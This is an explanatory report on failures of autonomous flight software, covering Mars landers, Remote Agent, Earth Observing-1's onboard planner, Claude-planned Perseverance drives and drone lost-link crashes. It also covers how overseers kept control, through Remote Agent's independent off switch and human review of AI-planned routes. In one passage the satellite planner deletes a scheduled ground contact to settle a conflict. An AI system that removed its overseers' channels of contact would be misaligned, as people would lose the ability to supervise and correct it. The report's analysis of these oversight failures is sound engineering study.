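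Thomas Young, who chaired an independent review of NASA's Mars programme, told the same committee that the software was not required to clear such signals. He adds in *Testimony of Thomas Young* that a system test might have exposed the problem, but the touchdown sensors were miswired during the test and nobody repeated it.

Engineers had another chance to catch the touchdown-signal fault before the landing. After NASA lost a Mars orbiter in September 1999, more than 50 senior engineers at JPL reviewed what could go wrong with the lander. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) records that they listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures, but had no concerns after Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described its software and testing to them.

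The cause remains only probable, because the lander sent no data during its descent. JPL's review board found strong evidence for the early shutdown but could not rule out six other explanations. The project had left out the radio link for descent data to save money, since the link would not have helped the lander to land. The board accepted that decision as sensible for a single project on a tight budget, but not for a programme that planned to send more landers.

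Hayden and Tumer point out that checking the altimeter could have prevented the shutdown. The software had just switched the radar off, but the radar's last reading would have been enough, because a lander that was 40 metres up a moment earlier could not yet have touched down.

Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), sent data as it descended to Mars on 19 October 2016, so investigators could reconstruct its crash in detail. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) traces the crash to the moment the parachute opened, three minutes after the lander entered the atmosphere. Schiaparelli swung so sharply that it rotated faster than its motion sensor could measure, and the sensor set a flag to indicate this. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth.

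Schiaparelli's engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. It lasted so much longer that the software's estimate of the lander's orientation went wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were hanging almost upside down.

This mattered once the radar came on, because the radar measured distance along the lander's own axis. To get the altitude, the software had to allow for the lander's tilt:

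altitude = measured distance × cos(tilt from vertical).

When a lander is upright, the cosine of its tilt is 1, so the altitude equals the measured distance. At a tilt of 165 degrees, the cosine is about −0.97, so a radar reading of 4 kilometres gives an altitude of −3.9 kilometres, which is below the ground.

The software detected that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. Its designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a faulty radar, but they also knew that the lander could not land without radar. So after more than five seconds of disagreement, the software used the radar readings anyway and combined them with the wrong tilt. This produced a negative altitude, which met the condition for dropping the parachute.

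The rule for shutting down the thrusters combined altitude and speed into a single energy figure. The large negative altitude brought this figure below the limit at once, so the thrusters stopped after three seconds. They should have fired for about 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. Schiaparelli fell the remaining 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres an hour, with its surface equipment already switched on.

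If the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded. ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, said the agency would then probably not have found the other weaknesses. A single successful landing is therefore limited evidence that the software is sound, because it shows only that the software handled that day's conditions.

Hakuto-R Mission 1, the first lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace, crashed on 26 April 2023 although its altimeter was working properly. As the lander approached its landing site, it crossed the rim of a crater, where the surface dropped by about 3 kilometres, so the measured altitude rose sharply. ispace (2023) explains that the software compared this reading with its own estimate, found a larger gap than it allowed for, treated the altimeter as faulty and rejected its readings from then on.

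The lander then carried out the rest of its braking almost perfectly, but about 5 kilometres too high. When its estimated altitude was zero, it had slowed to less than one metre per second. At that speed it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground, but it ran out of fuel first and fell.

ispace had added the filter to protect the lander from a broken altimeter. It later moved the landing site, after the main design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not properly represent the terrain on the new route. The limit in the filter was effectively an assumption about the landscape, and the new landscape did not fit it.

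### When two readings disagree

When two measurements disagree, software can detect that something is wrong but not which one to trust. Hakuto-R's software kept its own estimate, while Schiaparelli's kept its estimate of the tilt and forced in the radar data. Engineers had chosen both rules long before the landing, based on which part they expected to fail, and in each case the sensor they doubted was right.

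Mars Polar Lander had a similar weakness, although there is no evidence that it contributed to the loss. If the radar's measurement of velocity disagreed with the software's calculation, the software could in some cases reject good radar data and try to land without it. JPL's board thought such a landing was extremely unlikely to succeed.

A third, independent source of information can settle the question, and it can be a physical fact instead of another sensor. Schiaparelli's radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been upside down. The lander's altitude could not be negative either. Tolker-Nielsen recommends building such facts into the software as checks, along with fallback modes for landing in a degraded condition. ESA's investigators believed that Schiaparelli might still have landed after it misjudged its orientation, because the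 radar could have helped to work out which way was up.

These checks also need care. ESA sensibly recommends rejecting an altitude that changes from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second, but a general rule against sudden jumps would be close to the filter that led to Hakuto-R's crash. A negative altitude was physically impossible for Schiaparelli, but an altimeter should measure a sudden change of 3 kilometres when a lander crosses a cliff. It might also have helped if Hakuto-R's software had rechecked the altimeter once its readings settled, instead of rejecting it for the rest of the flight.

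JPL's board accepted that a lander could reasonably use a single set of equipment during its short descent, because backup equipment adds complications. But it criticised the software for lacking alternatives. Most phases of Mars Polar Lander's descent could begin only if one particular condition was met, so a single missed signal could stop the sequence. DART had the same flaw because it relied on a single condition, the 6.3-metre sphere.

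### Why restarting is a poor remedy

Many computer faults go away after a restart, so it is natural to build restarts into machines that run unattended. Lorraine Prokop and two teams of specialists spent two years collecting cases of unexpected software behaviour for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center. Her paper, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, analyses 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. About 90 per cent involved spacecraft, launch vehicles, aircraft or missiles, and the rest came from medicine and commerce. The list includes DART, Mars Polar Lander and Hakuto-R, but not Schiaparelli.

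Prokop separated software that produced wrong output from software that went silent, meaning it crashed or responded far too late. The teams then judged whether a restart would have fixed each problem.

| How the software failed | Incidents | Restart judged effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 47 | 1 |
| No output, or a long delay | 8 | 3 |
| All incidents | 55 | 4 |

Wrong output accounted for 85 per cent of the incidents. It is also harder to detect than a failure to respond. A watchdog timer detects when a computer has stopped responding and restarts it, but it does not detect a wrong altitude that arrives on time.

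A restart clears a program's working memory, which helps when the fault has built up there. The one case of wrong output that a restart would have fixed involved a Patriot missile battery in 1991. A rounding error in its software grew the longer the system ran, and the battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A restart would have reset the error to zero. But a restart leaves the program, its stored settings and its sensors unchanged. DART's navigation software restarted its calculations every few minutes and took in the same wrong velocity each time.

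Restarting also takes time, which a descending craft may not have. The lunar lander Beresheet, one of the eight silent failures on Prokop's list, crashed in 2019. Its computer restarted during the descent, and the restarts shut down the engine.

A restart would seldom have helped in the serious, documented failures on Prokop's list. Prokop's teams made these judgements in hindsight, and Prokop calls them subjective, but the finding would still be true if the teams had misjudged several cases. The figure of four in 55 does not mean that restarts work only 7 per cent of the time in general, because the teams looked for incidents that had caused deaths, losses, delays or close calls, and a crash that a restart fixed in a few seconds would seldom have qualified.

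A second computer running the same program is not much protection either, because both will make the same mistake. Having different programmers write the second version helps less than one might expect. Prokop cites an experiment in which separately written programs based on the same specification failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Programmers working from the same specification can all leave out the same thing, and the teams judged that extra code could have prevented 40 per cent of the 55 incidents. Prokop therefore recommends writing separate requirements for a backup and testing it separately.

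Some of the incidents ended well because people on board or on the ground had time to act. In 1968, part of Apollo 8's computer memory was accidentally erased, and people repaired the damage manually. In 1969, a wrongly set switch sent Apollo 10's lunar module tumbling, and its crew regained control by hand. Nobody can intervene like this during a lander's last minutes above Mars, so the lander has to detect wrong output itself.

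A NASA bulletin on the study recommends independent monitoring of critical automation, by people or by other software. DART's collision-avoidance system was not independent in practice because it lacked its own measurement of the distance to the satellite, although its separate logic and separate job would have made it look independent on a diagram.

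## Software that makes its own plans aboard a spacecraft

The spacecraft described so far carried out instructions that engineers had written in advance, even in emergencies. NASA has also flown software that receives goals and works out the commands itself. This software is technically the closest thing to an AI agent in the spacecraft record, but it plans by searching through rules that engineers wrote, while an AI agent relies on a trained model.

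Remote Agent was the first program of this kind to control a spacecraft. It flew on Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA launched in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies.

### From a goal to a command

Operators normally send a spacecraft a sequence of dozens or hundreds of commands, each with its own start time. If a fault interrupts the sequence, the craft often drops it and waits in safe mode. Cassini could restart its engine burn at Saturn without help, but Pell, Sawyer and colleagues point out in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that its engineers had designed that sequence specially and could not reuse it for other tasks.

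Remote Agent's operators gave it goals instead. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) report in *Remote Agent Experiment* that the flight had only two goals. One was to spend an hour a day working out the craft's position from pictures of asteroids, and the other was to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Three programs turned these goals into commands.

| Part | What it received | What it returned |
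|---|---|---|
| Planner | Goals and the craft's current state | A plan with activities, their order and flexible start and end times |
| Executive | The plan and reports on the craft's state | Commands to the ordinary flight software, or a request for a new plan |
| Diagnosis program, called Livingstone | The executive's commands and the sensor readings | The most likely state of each device and, on request, a repair |

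The planner's model of the spacecraft was largely a list of constraints. For example, the engine needed 2,416 watts and a steady heading, and the camera had to point at an asteroid while photographing it. To meet the navigation goal, the planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures and added the turns needed to aim the camera. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce, so the other two programs had to handle anything urgent.

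When the executive switched on the camera, for example, Livingstone predicted what the sensors should then show. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of faults that explained all of them. If the switch sensor showed "off" while current was flowing to the camera, a broken sensor would explain the readings better than a broken switch. Livingstone could also look for the easiest repair, such as repeating a command or resetting a device. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the craft on standby and requested a new plan that did not use the broken device. Remote Agent's standby lasted only until the new plan was ready, whereas a craft in ordinary safe mode waits for people to intervene.

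### Two threads waiting for each other

NASA originally planned to make Remote Agent part of Deep Space 1's regular flight software. In March 1997 it overhauled that software and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days, later shortened to two. A fault on 6 May 1999 put the probe into safe mode, and the recovery used up a week the team had set aside. The project skipped a 12-hour warm-up that would have run without onboard planning and went straight to the two-day test.

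Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. The engineers soon became nervous because the planner wasn't searching for a plan the way it had in a ground test the day before, though the conditions should have been identical. They later found that the spacecraft and the ground copy had different files of target asteroids, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, but it still found a valid plan.

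The team had made the camera's power switch appear stuck on, and Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera running. It turned the probe, photographed asteroids and started the engine. But at about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the engineers realised that Remote Agent had not switched the engine off on schedule. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft were healthy. The engineers collected what information they could, then ended the run with about 70 per cent of the objectives met. By late afternoon they had found the cause: two of the executive's threads, parts of a program that run side by side, were each waiting for the other.

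JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gives Remote Agent much of the credit for this diagnosis and quotes a team member as saying that it listed possible reasons for the bug. That seems generous, because in Bernard and colleagues' fuller account, engineers traced the bug using data sent down from the craft. Livingstone's model covered the spacecraft's hardware, not Remote Agent's own code, so it could identify a stuck switch but had no way to detect that the executive was stuck.

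Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code. In simplified form, thread A ran this loop:

```
repeat forever:
    if event_1.count == my_count:    (nothing new has happened)
        sleep until event_1 occurs
    my_count = event_1.count
    signal event_2
```

Thread B did the reverse, sleeping until event 2 and signalling event 1. Each signal added one to that event's count. If event 1 occurred while A was busy, A would find at its next check that the count had changed, and would carry on without sleeping. The count therefore protected A from missing a signal, except during the short gap between the check and the sleep. Suppose the count stands at 7:

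1. A compares the two counts, finds that both are 7 and is about to sleep.
2. The processor switches to B, which signals event 1. The count rises to 8, but A is not asleep yet, so the signal wakes nothing.
3. B finishes its work and sleeps until event 2.
4. The processor returns to A, which does not repeat the check and goes to sleep until event 1.

A will signal event 2 only after it wakes, and B will signal event 1 only after it wakes, so neither ever wakes. Programmers call this standstill a deadlock. An error that depends on which thread acts first is called a race condition. The remedy is to make the check and the sleep a single step that no other thread can interrupt.

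### Why 300 hours of tests missed it

The deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests on JPL's flight testbed. JPL put the total number of ground runs at about 3,000. If every run had the same independent chance of a deadlock, 3,000 runs without one would make a chance above one in 1,000 unlikely. But the chance was probably different in flight, because the order in which threads run depends on what else the computer is doing. Testers did not control that order, so more runs on the same equipment might have added little.

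A model checker avoids this problem by trying every possible order of the threads' steps. In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center applied one called SPIN to part of the executive. They first had to reduce about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks, but each run then took at most 20 seconds. They found five errors, one of which was the same gap between a check and a sleep, in a different part of the code.

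The group was trying out the method and lacked the resources to check the whole executive, and programmers wrote the code that failed in flight after the group had finished, so it would be unfair to say that NASA ignored a warning. Still, searching the new code for a known mistake might have caught it.

After the failure, the group tried again without being told where the bug was. On a Friday afternoon some of them began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a model from those lines, and by Sunday morning the checker had found the deadlock. This is good evidence that model checking can catch such errors, though the group knew that the fault involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several of them recognised the pattern from 1997. A checker also examines only a simplified model of the code, and the simplification can leave out the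 bug.

The planner was also hard to test because it might face so many situations. Its testers had made sure that every pair of values for the main settings occurred together in some test, but one failure depended on three values at once: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next pictures were due and how long the craft needed to turn. Late in the project, the engineers used their knowledge of the planner to find 25 moments in the two-day run at which the structure of the plan would change. They ran 88 tests around those moments, instead of one for each of the 172,800 seconds at which the planner might have to start again, and found two more bugs. They also estimated that for about 0.5 per cent of starting times, the planner would not find a plan in time.

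### The off switch and the second run

Deep Space 1's ordinary flight software kept running underneath Remote Agent, and a single command from controllers or the craft's own fault protection could shut Remote Agent down. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that a small manager program carried every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the craft. When the manager received the shutdown command, it cut off the messages and then ended Remote Agent. The manager was part of the ordinary flight software, so the shutdown did not depend on Remote Agent working properly.

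The engineers also set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly earlier than the fault protection did. If Remote Agent failed to fix a problem quickly enough, the fault protection would shut it down and deal with the problem in the usual way. Nayak and colleagues write that this tight control helped to persuade the project team that controllers could easily take back control of the spacecraft. The value of an off switch depends on the state it leaves the system in, and this one worked well because older, simpler software could fly the spacecraft alone.

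The team quickly wrote a patch for the deadlock and a six-hour test to cover the remaining objectives, and tried both overnight on a ground computer. The project's managers accepted the new test but refused to send the patch, because they thought the patch needed more testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. The team prepared a procedure in case it did.

Leaving the known bug in place was probably safer than patching it. The bug was rare and had done no harm, controllers could switch Remote Agent off, and nobody could be sure what a hurried patch might break. The team had reasoned this way for months. From January 1999 a board reviewed every proposed fix and rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten, often choosing instead to restrict the test so that the bug would not arise. DART's engineers later took the opposite course with their late change to a navigation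 setting.

The second run, on Friday 21 May, included three simulated faults. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that appeared to have failed, correctly traced a false reading to a sensor, and switched to other thrusters when one seemed to be stuck. A real fault also occurred. A message about the engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the program's estimate of what the engine was doing was wrong. The engineers had known this could happen, but they had considered the fix, resending the readings at regular intervals, beyond the scope of an experiment. The error turned out to be harmless, and Remote Agent completed the test.

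The team reported meeting 100 per cent of its objectives. These were to show that Remote Agent could do certain things, such as make a plan on board or recover from a fault, but not that it could do them reliably. Remote Agent ran for about 35 hours in all and had two unplanned software problems, one of which ended the first run early.

### Four layers of checks on Earth Observing-1

NASA's next major test of onboard planning, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, lasted much longer. It began running in 2003 on Earth Observing-1, a satellite that photographed the Earth's surface. The software could examine a picture on board and schedule more pictures of the same place if it detected something of interest, such as an eruption or a flood. The satellite was close to Earth but had only about eight chances a day to communicate, so the software often worked with nobody watching.

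*Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, describes how each layer of the software checked the one above it, with some overlap between the checks. A planner called CASPER scheduled activities over tens of minutes. An executive called SCL turned them into commands over seconds, and checked the satellite's condition before and after each command. The ordinary flight software could still reject a dangerous command, whatever its source. Specialists on each part of the satellite listed the possible hazards, and the engineers added every safeguard they could build with reasonable effort.

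| Layer | Instrument left on too long | Instrument exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that a timely "off" command follows each "on" | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Switches the instrument off if it has run too long | Blocks a turn if the covers are open |
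| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into safe mode |

Tran and colleagues recount four anomalies. In one, on 1 April 2004, a timing bug made a step in processing a picture of Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, appear to have failed. The planner cancelled one of the two later steps that depended on it, which was an hour away. It had already committed to the other and was too late to cancel it, so the executive, the layer below the planner, blocked that step.

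On 15 July 2004 the executive did not switch on the satellite's transmitter because the transmitter's voltage reading was wrong. The reading was valid only when the transmitter was already on, so the rule requiring a correct voltage could never be met. Testing had missed the mistake because the simulator had no real transmitter and always showed the "on" voltage. Another rule prevented the executive from erasing the stored pictures before it had sent them to Earth, so operators were able to retrieve them manually.

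The third anomaly began on 31 January 2005, when the operators held an unscheduled contact and switched the transmitter on manually. The planner already had a later contact on its schedule, which began by switching the transmitter from off to on. Because the transmitter was now on, the planner detected a conflict and deleted the later contact. The operators then switched the transmitter off, which removed the conflict, but the planner did not restore the contact because its start time was too close.

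In the last case, on 26 February 2005, the computer was too busy to register that an instrument cover had closed, so the executive sent the command again. The second command did no harm because the cover was already closed.

In all four cases, the hardware was working and the software responded cautiously to a false alarm. Usually the only result was some lost work. The deleted contact is more worrying, because people supervise a satellite through its contacts, and the planner treated removing one as an ordinary way to settle a scheduling conflict. Losing a contact mattered little on a satellite with several more chances to communicate that day, but it could matter a great deal on a probe that communicates with Earth once a week.

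The layers were also less independent than the table suggests. The planner learned about the satellite's condition from the executive's database, so one wrong entry could mislead both layers, as it did in April 2004. Tran and colleagues recommend checking more than one reading before treating a command as failed. In the two transmitter cases, though, the engineers removed the rule that had caused the trouble. They judged this safe, and it probably was, but repeated false alarms can lead engineers to remove safeguards one by one.

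Tran and colleagues report that the most common type of error was a mistake in the planner's or executive's model of the satellite. They do not give the total number of anomalies or successful operations, so their account explains how such software fails but not how often.

### Did Remote Agent set autonomy back?

Ron Garret, who led the development of one of Remote Agent's main components at JPL, calls the experiment a great technological success but a "political disaster" in *The Remote Agent Experiment* (2012). He thinks it was the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since.

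The first half of this is fair if success means showing that something is possible. The second half is harder to accept as stated, because the Autonomous Sciencecraft was planning its own observations on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite within five years, and a later version of Livingstone joined it in 2004. Garret also makes a narrower claim, that no interplanetary spacecraft had since been under fully autonomous control. Earth Observing-1 doesn't contradict that claim because it never left Earth orbit.

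Remote Agent may not have caused the gap. NASA had already downgraded it from flight software to an experiment two years before the deadlock, so the reluctance began before the bug. Nayak and colleagues, writing soon after the flight, believed that missions had become more willing to use such software. They and Garret all worked on Remote Agent, so neither view is independent.

Project managers also had practical reasons to hesitate. Bernard and colleagues put the total development cost at $8 million. They admit that writing the goals was a "black art" that only one or two people on the team could perform, and that they could not keep up with late changes to the spacecraft because they had to repeat the tests after every change to the model. A project manager could reasonably turn down software with these problems even if it had never deadlocked.

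Mars rovers gained autonomy one task at a time. Curiosity and Perseverance use onboard vision to judge hazards, steer and pursue scientific targets (Wang, *Space AI*, 2025). Onboard planning of the day's work came later. According to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), Perseverance received a planner in late 2023, more than 24 years after Remote Agent's flight, and the planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent.

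The planner on the Perseverance rover decides when to carry out activities, which saves time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). A schedule made on Earth has to leave spare time in case an activity runs long, and the planner can use that time if the activity finishes early. Scheduling activities is a much smaller job than running a whole spacecraft.

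### The drives that Claude planned

The Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, both times along routes planned with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude did all of its work on Earth before controllers sent the commands, and it never controlled the rover.

Human planners normally mark out a rover's route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how an AI did this job using orbital images and slope data. The AI identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path with waypoints.

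According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that covered more than 500,000 variables, reviewed the route and made minor changes. Once the rover set off, its own navigation software, AutoNav, steered it around obstacles between the waypoints.

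The two organisations' accounts differ on how much people contributed. JPL says the route was made without input from human route planners, using the same images and data that they use. But Anthropic writes that Claude had not seen the rover's ground-level pictures. Engineers used those pictures to see the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and they adjusted the route. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers, and an earlier one, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

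The correction shows why the human review was useful. The engineers had pictures that Claude lacked, which made their check independent in a way that DART's collision-avoidance system was not.

The drives are therefore evidence about AI planning under close supervision. The signal delay prevented engineers from steering the rover live, but they could still inspect every command before it left Earth, and a bad route would only have taken them some time to fix. The engineers expect Claude to halve route-planning time. The actual saving will depend on how carefully they keep checking its routes, and two successful drives are too few to show how often those routes would need correcting.

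## What a drone does when its control link fails

The engineers who checked Claude's routes for Perseverance could take their time, because the rover stayed put until they had finished. A drone crew also prepares a route for its aircraft to fly alone, in case the radio link fails. But the aircraft keeps moving, and a route that was safe at take-off may be dangerous two hours later. The drone must come down before its fuel runs out, so its lost-link procedure has to cover the rest of the flight.

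### From silence to a landing

A working link carries a steady stream of messages, even when the pilot isn't touching the controls. The aircraft's computer tracks the time since the last valid message and declares the link lost when that time passes a set limit. The limit can't be too short, because links often drop out briefly, for instance when the aircraft banks and a wing comes between its antenna and the ground station. A spacecraft's command-loss timer works the same way, but over days instead of seconds or minutes.

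The aircraft then tries to regain the signal. If it uses a direct radio link, it may have dropped below the horizon as seen from the ground antenna, and climbing helps. Over flat ground, the greatest range is roughly

range in kilometres = 4.1 × √(height in metres).

A direct radio link can reach about 130 kilometres when the drone is at a height of 1,000 metres, and about 225 kilometres at 3,000 metres. Climbing does little to help a drone that uses a satellite link, but turning may point its antenna back at the satellite.

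If the signal doesn't return, the drone follows a preloaded route, usually back towards base. The route is a list of waypoints with a height and speed for each. At the end the drone circles, ideally within range of another crew. Predators and the larger Reapers have a separate crew at the airfield for take-off and landing. That crew has its own direct radio link and may be able to take control when the satellite link has failed.

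The last step of a lost-link procedure depends on the aircraft. The British Army's Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone, can land by itself. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Watchkeeper 006* (2016), an inquiry into one of its crashes, its procedure ends at an emergency recovery location. Early Predators could not land without a pilot, so one that never regained its link would circle until it ran out of fuel. Drones on test ranges often have a third option, flight termination, which means deliberately crashing the aircraft before it can reach a populated area.

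### Keeping the plan up to date

Suppose a drone takes off from a base on a plain with instructions to fly straight home at 2,500 metres if it loses its link. The crew then sends it over a 3,000-metre ridge to watch the valley beyond. If the link fails there and the crew has not changed the plan, the drone will fly into the ridge. Its software will have worked correctly. The crew's failure to update the plan, like the wrong antenna setting aboard Mars Global Surveyor, will have had no visible effect until the link failed.

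| Part of the plan | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|
| Height | Higher ground between the aircraft and its base |
| Route | Newly closed airspace, other aircraft, storms |
| Circling point | No crew within radio range |
| Waiting time and landing site | Fuel already used, stronger headwinds, fog at the airfield |

Watchkeeper's ground computer checks flight commands against terrain and airspace, and checks whether the aircraft could glide to a recovery location if its engine stopped. These checks run on the ground, so nobody can send the aircraft a corrected plan once the link has failed.

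Losing the link can also make navigation worse. If satellite positioning fails, Watchkeeper can work out its position from the distance and direction of its data link. If the link fails too, it has to estimate its position from its last known position and its own measurements of motion. A steady speed error of one metre per second would put that estimate 3.6 kilometres out after an hour.

The right response also depends on the stage of the flight. If Watchkeeper loses contact during an approach, it breaks off the landing and starts the lost-link procedure. That makes sense if it has plenty of fuel, but less so if its engine is failing. The crew can switch off this response beforehand.

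### Drones that did not return

On 2 August 2010 a Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, lost its control link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The Navy had programmed it to return to base, but FlightGlobal reports that it veered northwest, away from the base. A Navy captain confirmed in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) that it flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) and entered restricted airspace near Washington. It was still about 40 miles from the capital, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

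The operators regained control by switching to a spare ground control station, which suggests that the aircraft could still receive commands and that at least part of the problem lay with the first station. The helicopter had also failed to follow its programmed procedure for a lost link, which the Navy blamed on a "software anomaly."

No such remedy worked for an armed Reaper over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009. Its crew lost control during a combat mission, and the aircraft stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. Repeated attempts to regain control failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, which draws on a New York Times report about leaked Pentagon documents. The Air Force then sent an F-15E fighter, which hit the drone with a missile before the drone could reach Tajikistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in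 Afghanistan* says the Reaper struck a mountainside and there were no reports of civilian injuries.

A Reaper that loses its link should head home or circle, so this one either had a faulty lost-link plan or did not follow its plan. The Air Force gave no cause in its first statement. Shooting the drone down was in effect an external flight termination, possible only because a fighter could reach it in time.

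Other drones disappeared, including a Predator that lost its return link in May 2009. The return link carries data from the aircraft to the crew, so without it a crew may still be able to send commands but can't see their effect. The Predator never came back to base, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) states that nobody located a crash site.

Another Predator vanished in September 2017, about 16 hours into its mission. The U.S. Air Force investigator concluded that the cause was a lost link and a failure to restore it "for unknown reasons". This explains why the crew lost control, but not why the aircraft did not return. Without the wreckage, nobody can tell whether the lost-link plan was wrong, whether the aircraft did not follow it, or whether a wider failure, such as an electrical one, disabled both the radio and the aircraft.

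As with safe mode, these cases can't show how often the procedure works, because successful recoveries rarely make the news.

### Global Hawk: an unintended order and a bad number

Two accidents in 1999 involved commands that a drone should not have received. Global Hawk, a large, high-flying US surveillance aircraft, follows a stored plan, which its crew changes with a keyboard and mouse instead of steering by hand.

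On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk was flying over China Lake in California while a team at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada tested equipment for a later Global Hawk flight. The team was testing the flight-termination system, which is meant to protect people on the ground, on the same frequency. The airborne Global Hawk received the test signal, shut down its engine and dived into the ground. The aircraft was healthy, and its radio and software worked as designed. It crashed because the two test ranges had failed to coordinate their use of the frequency.

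The second accident happened that December at Edwards Air Force Base, also in California. A Global Hawk had landed safely and was following its stored taxi instructions, which at one point set a speed of 155 knots (287 kilometres an hour). The aircraft accelerated, ran off the paved surface and damaged its nose when the front landing gear collapsed. No aircraft should taxi at close to that speed, so an upper limit in the software could have caught the mistake. ESA's investigators drew a similar lesson from Schiaparelli's negative altitude.

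### Watchkeeper: a landing registered 99 metres up

The inquiry into the loss of the Watchkeeper drone WK006 provides the best evidence on flight software that acts before its crew can, because it published a timed record of what the software did. The crew could send commands throughout, so this was not a lost-link accident. But a Watchkeeper crew only sends orders, such as a route or an instruction to land, and the flight computer moves the aircraft's controls to carry them out.

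On 2 November 2015 WK006 was returning to Boscombe Down, an airfield in southern England, in fog. To recognise a landing, its software first waited for its laser altimeters, which measure height by bouncing light off the ground, to read less than one metre. It then looked for the jolt of a touchdown, using the rule

change in vertical acceleration − pitch rate > 7, for a tenth of a second.

Acceleration is in metres per second squared, and pitch rate, the speed at which the nose is rising, is in degrees per second. When the main wheels touch the runway, the acceleration jumps and the nose drops, and both raise the total. But a fast enough drop can meet the condition by itself. In otherwise steady flight, a nose falling at 8 degrees per second gives 0 − (−8) = 8.

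WK006 began each approach with cloud just below it. The altimeters' lasers reflected off the cloud, giving readings of less than a metre. On the first two approaches, the software started checking for a touchdown, did not complete the landing sequence within 2.8 seconds, and broke off the approach.

The crew discussed the problem, then selected Master Override, which disables all automatic aborts. The advice was to use it when another go-around might put people at greater risk. WK006 still had fuel for more than seven hours, although the forecast indicated that the weather was unlikely to improve that afternoon.

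| Seconds before impact | Height | What happened on the third approach |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 110 m | The altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 m, and the software began looking for a touchdown |
| 61 | | The software registered a touchdown, then a bounce |
| 59 | | The 2.8-second limit passed, but the override prevented an abort |
| 58.5 | 99 m | The software registered that the aircraft was on the ground |
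| 22.5 | 41 m | The software rejected both altimeters as unreliable |
| 1.7 | 7 m | The software started the landing manoeuvre and skipped to the steps that follow a landing |
| 1.5 | | It moved the tail surfaces to press the nose wheel onto the runway |
| 0 | 0 m | The aircraft hit the runway with its nose 35 degrees down |

Nobody could have reacted in the last second and a half, but for almost a minute before that the crew could have saved the aircraft by aborting the landing manually. Master Override does not block a manual abort, and any abort resets the software to "in the air". The crew had little reason to abort, because their screens briefly showed that the aircraft had "jumped" and repeated a timeout warning they had already seen on the two earlier approaches.

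The software had enough information to correct itself. It rejected the altimeters 22.5 seconds before impact but kept the conclusion it had drawn from them. A mechanical switch on the nose wheel stopped the high-powered laser from firing on the ground, but the flight computer did not use the switch to determine whether the aircraft had landed. Thales, the manufacturer, had removed a similar switch from the main wheels because it had sometimes failed on an older drone and rough airstrips might damage it. Those were fair reasons not to depend on a switch alone, but the nose-wheel switch could still have been an independent check.

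It would be unfair to blame only the crew for disabling the protection that had worked twice. Under the official checklist, they already routinely switched off another abort, the one triggered by being too close to the ground, because cloud caused false alarms.

Another Watchkeeper, WK031, had already crashed in October 2014 after its system registered a landing during the final approach, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. The Army resumed flying in March 2015, and Thales was still outlining possible modifications that June, less than five months before WK006 crashed.

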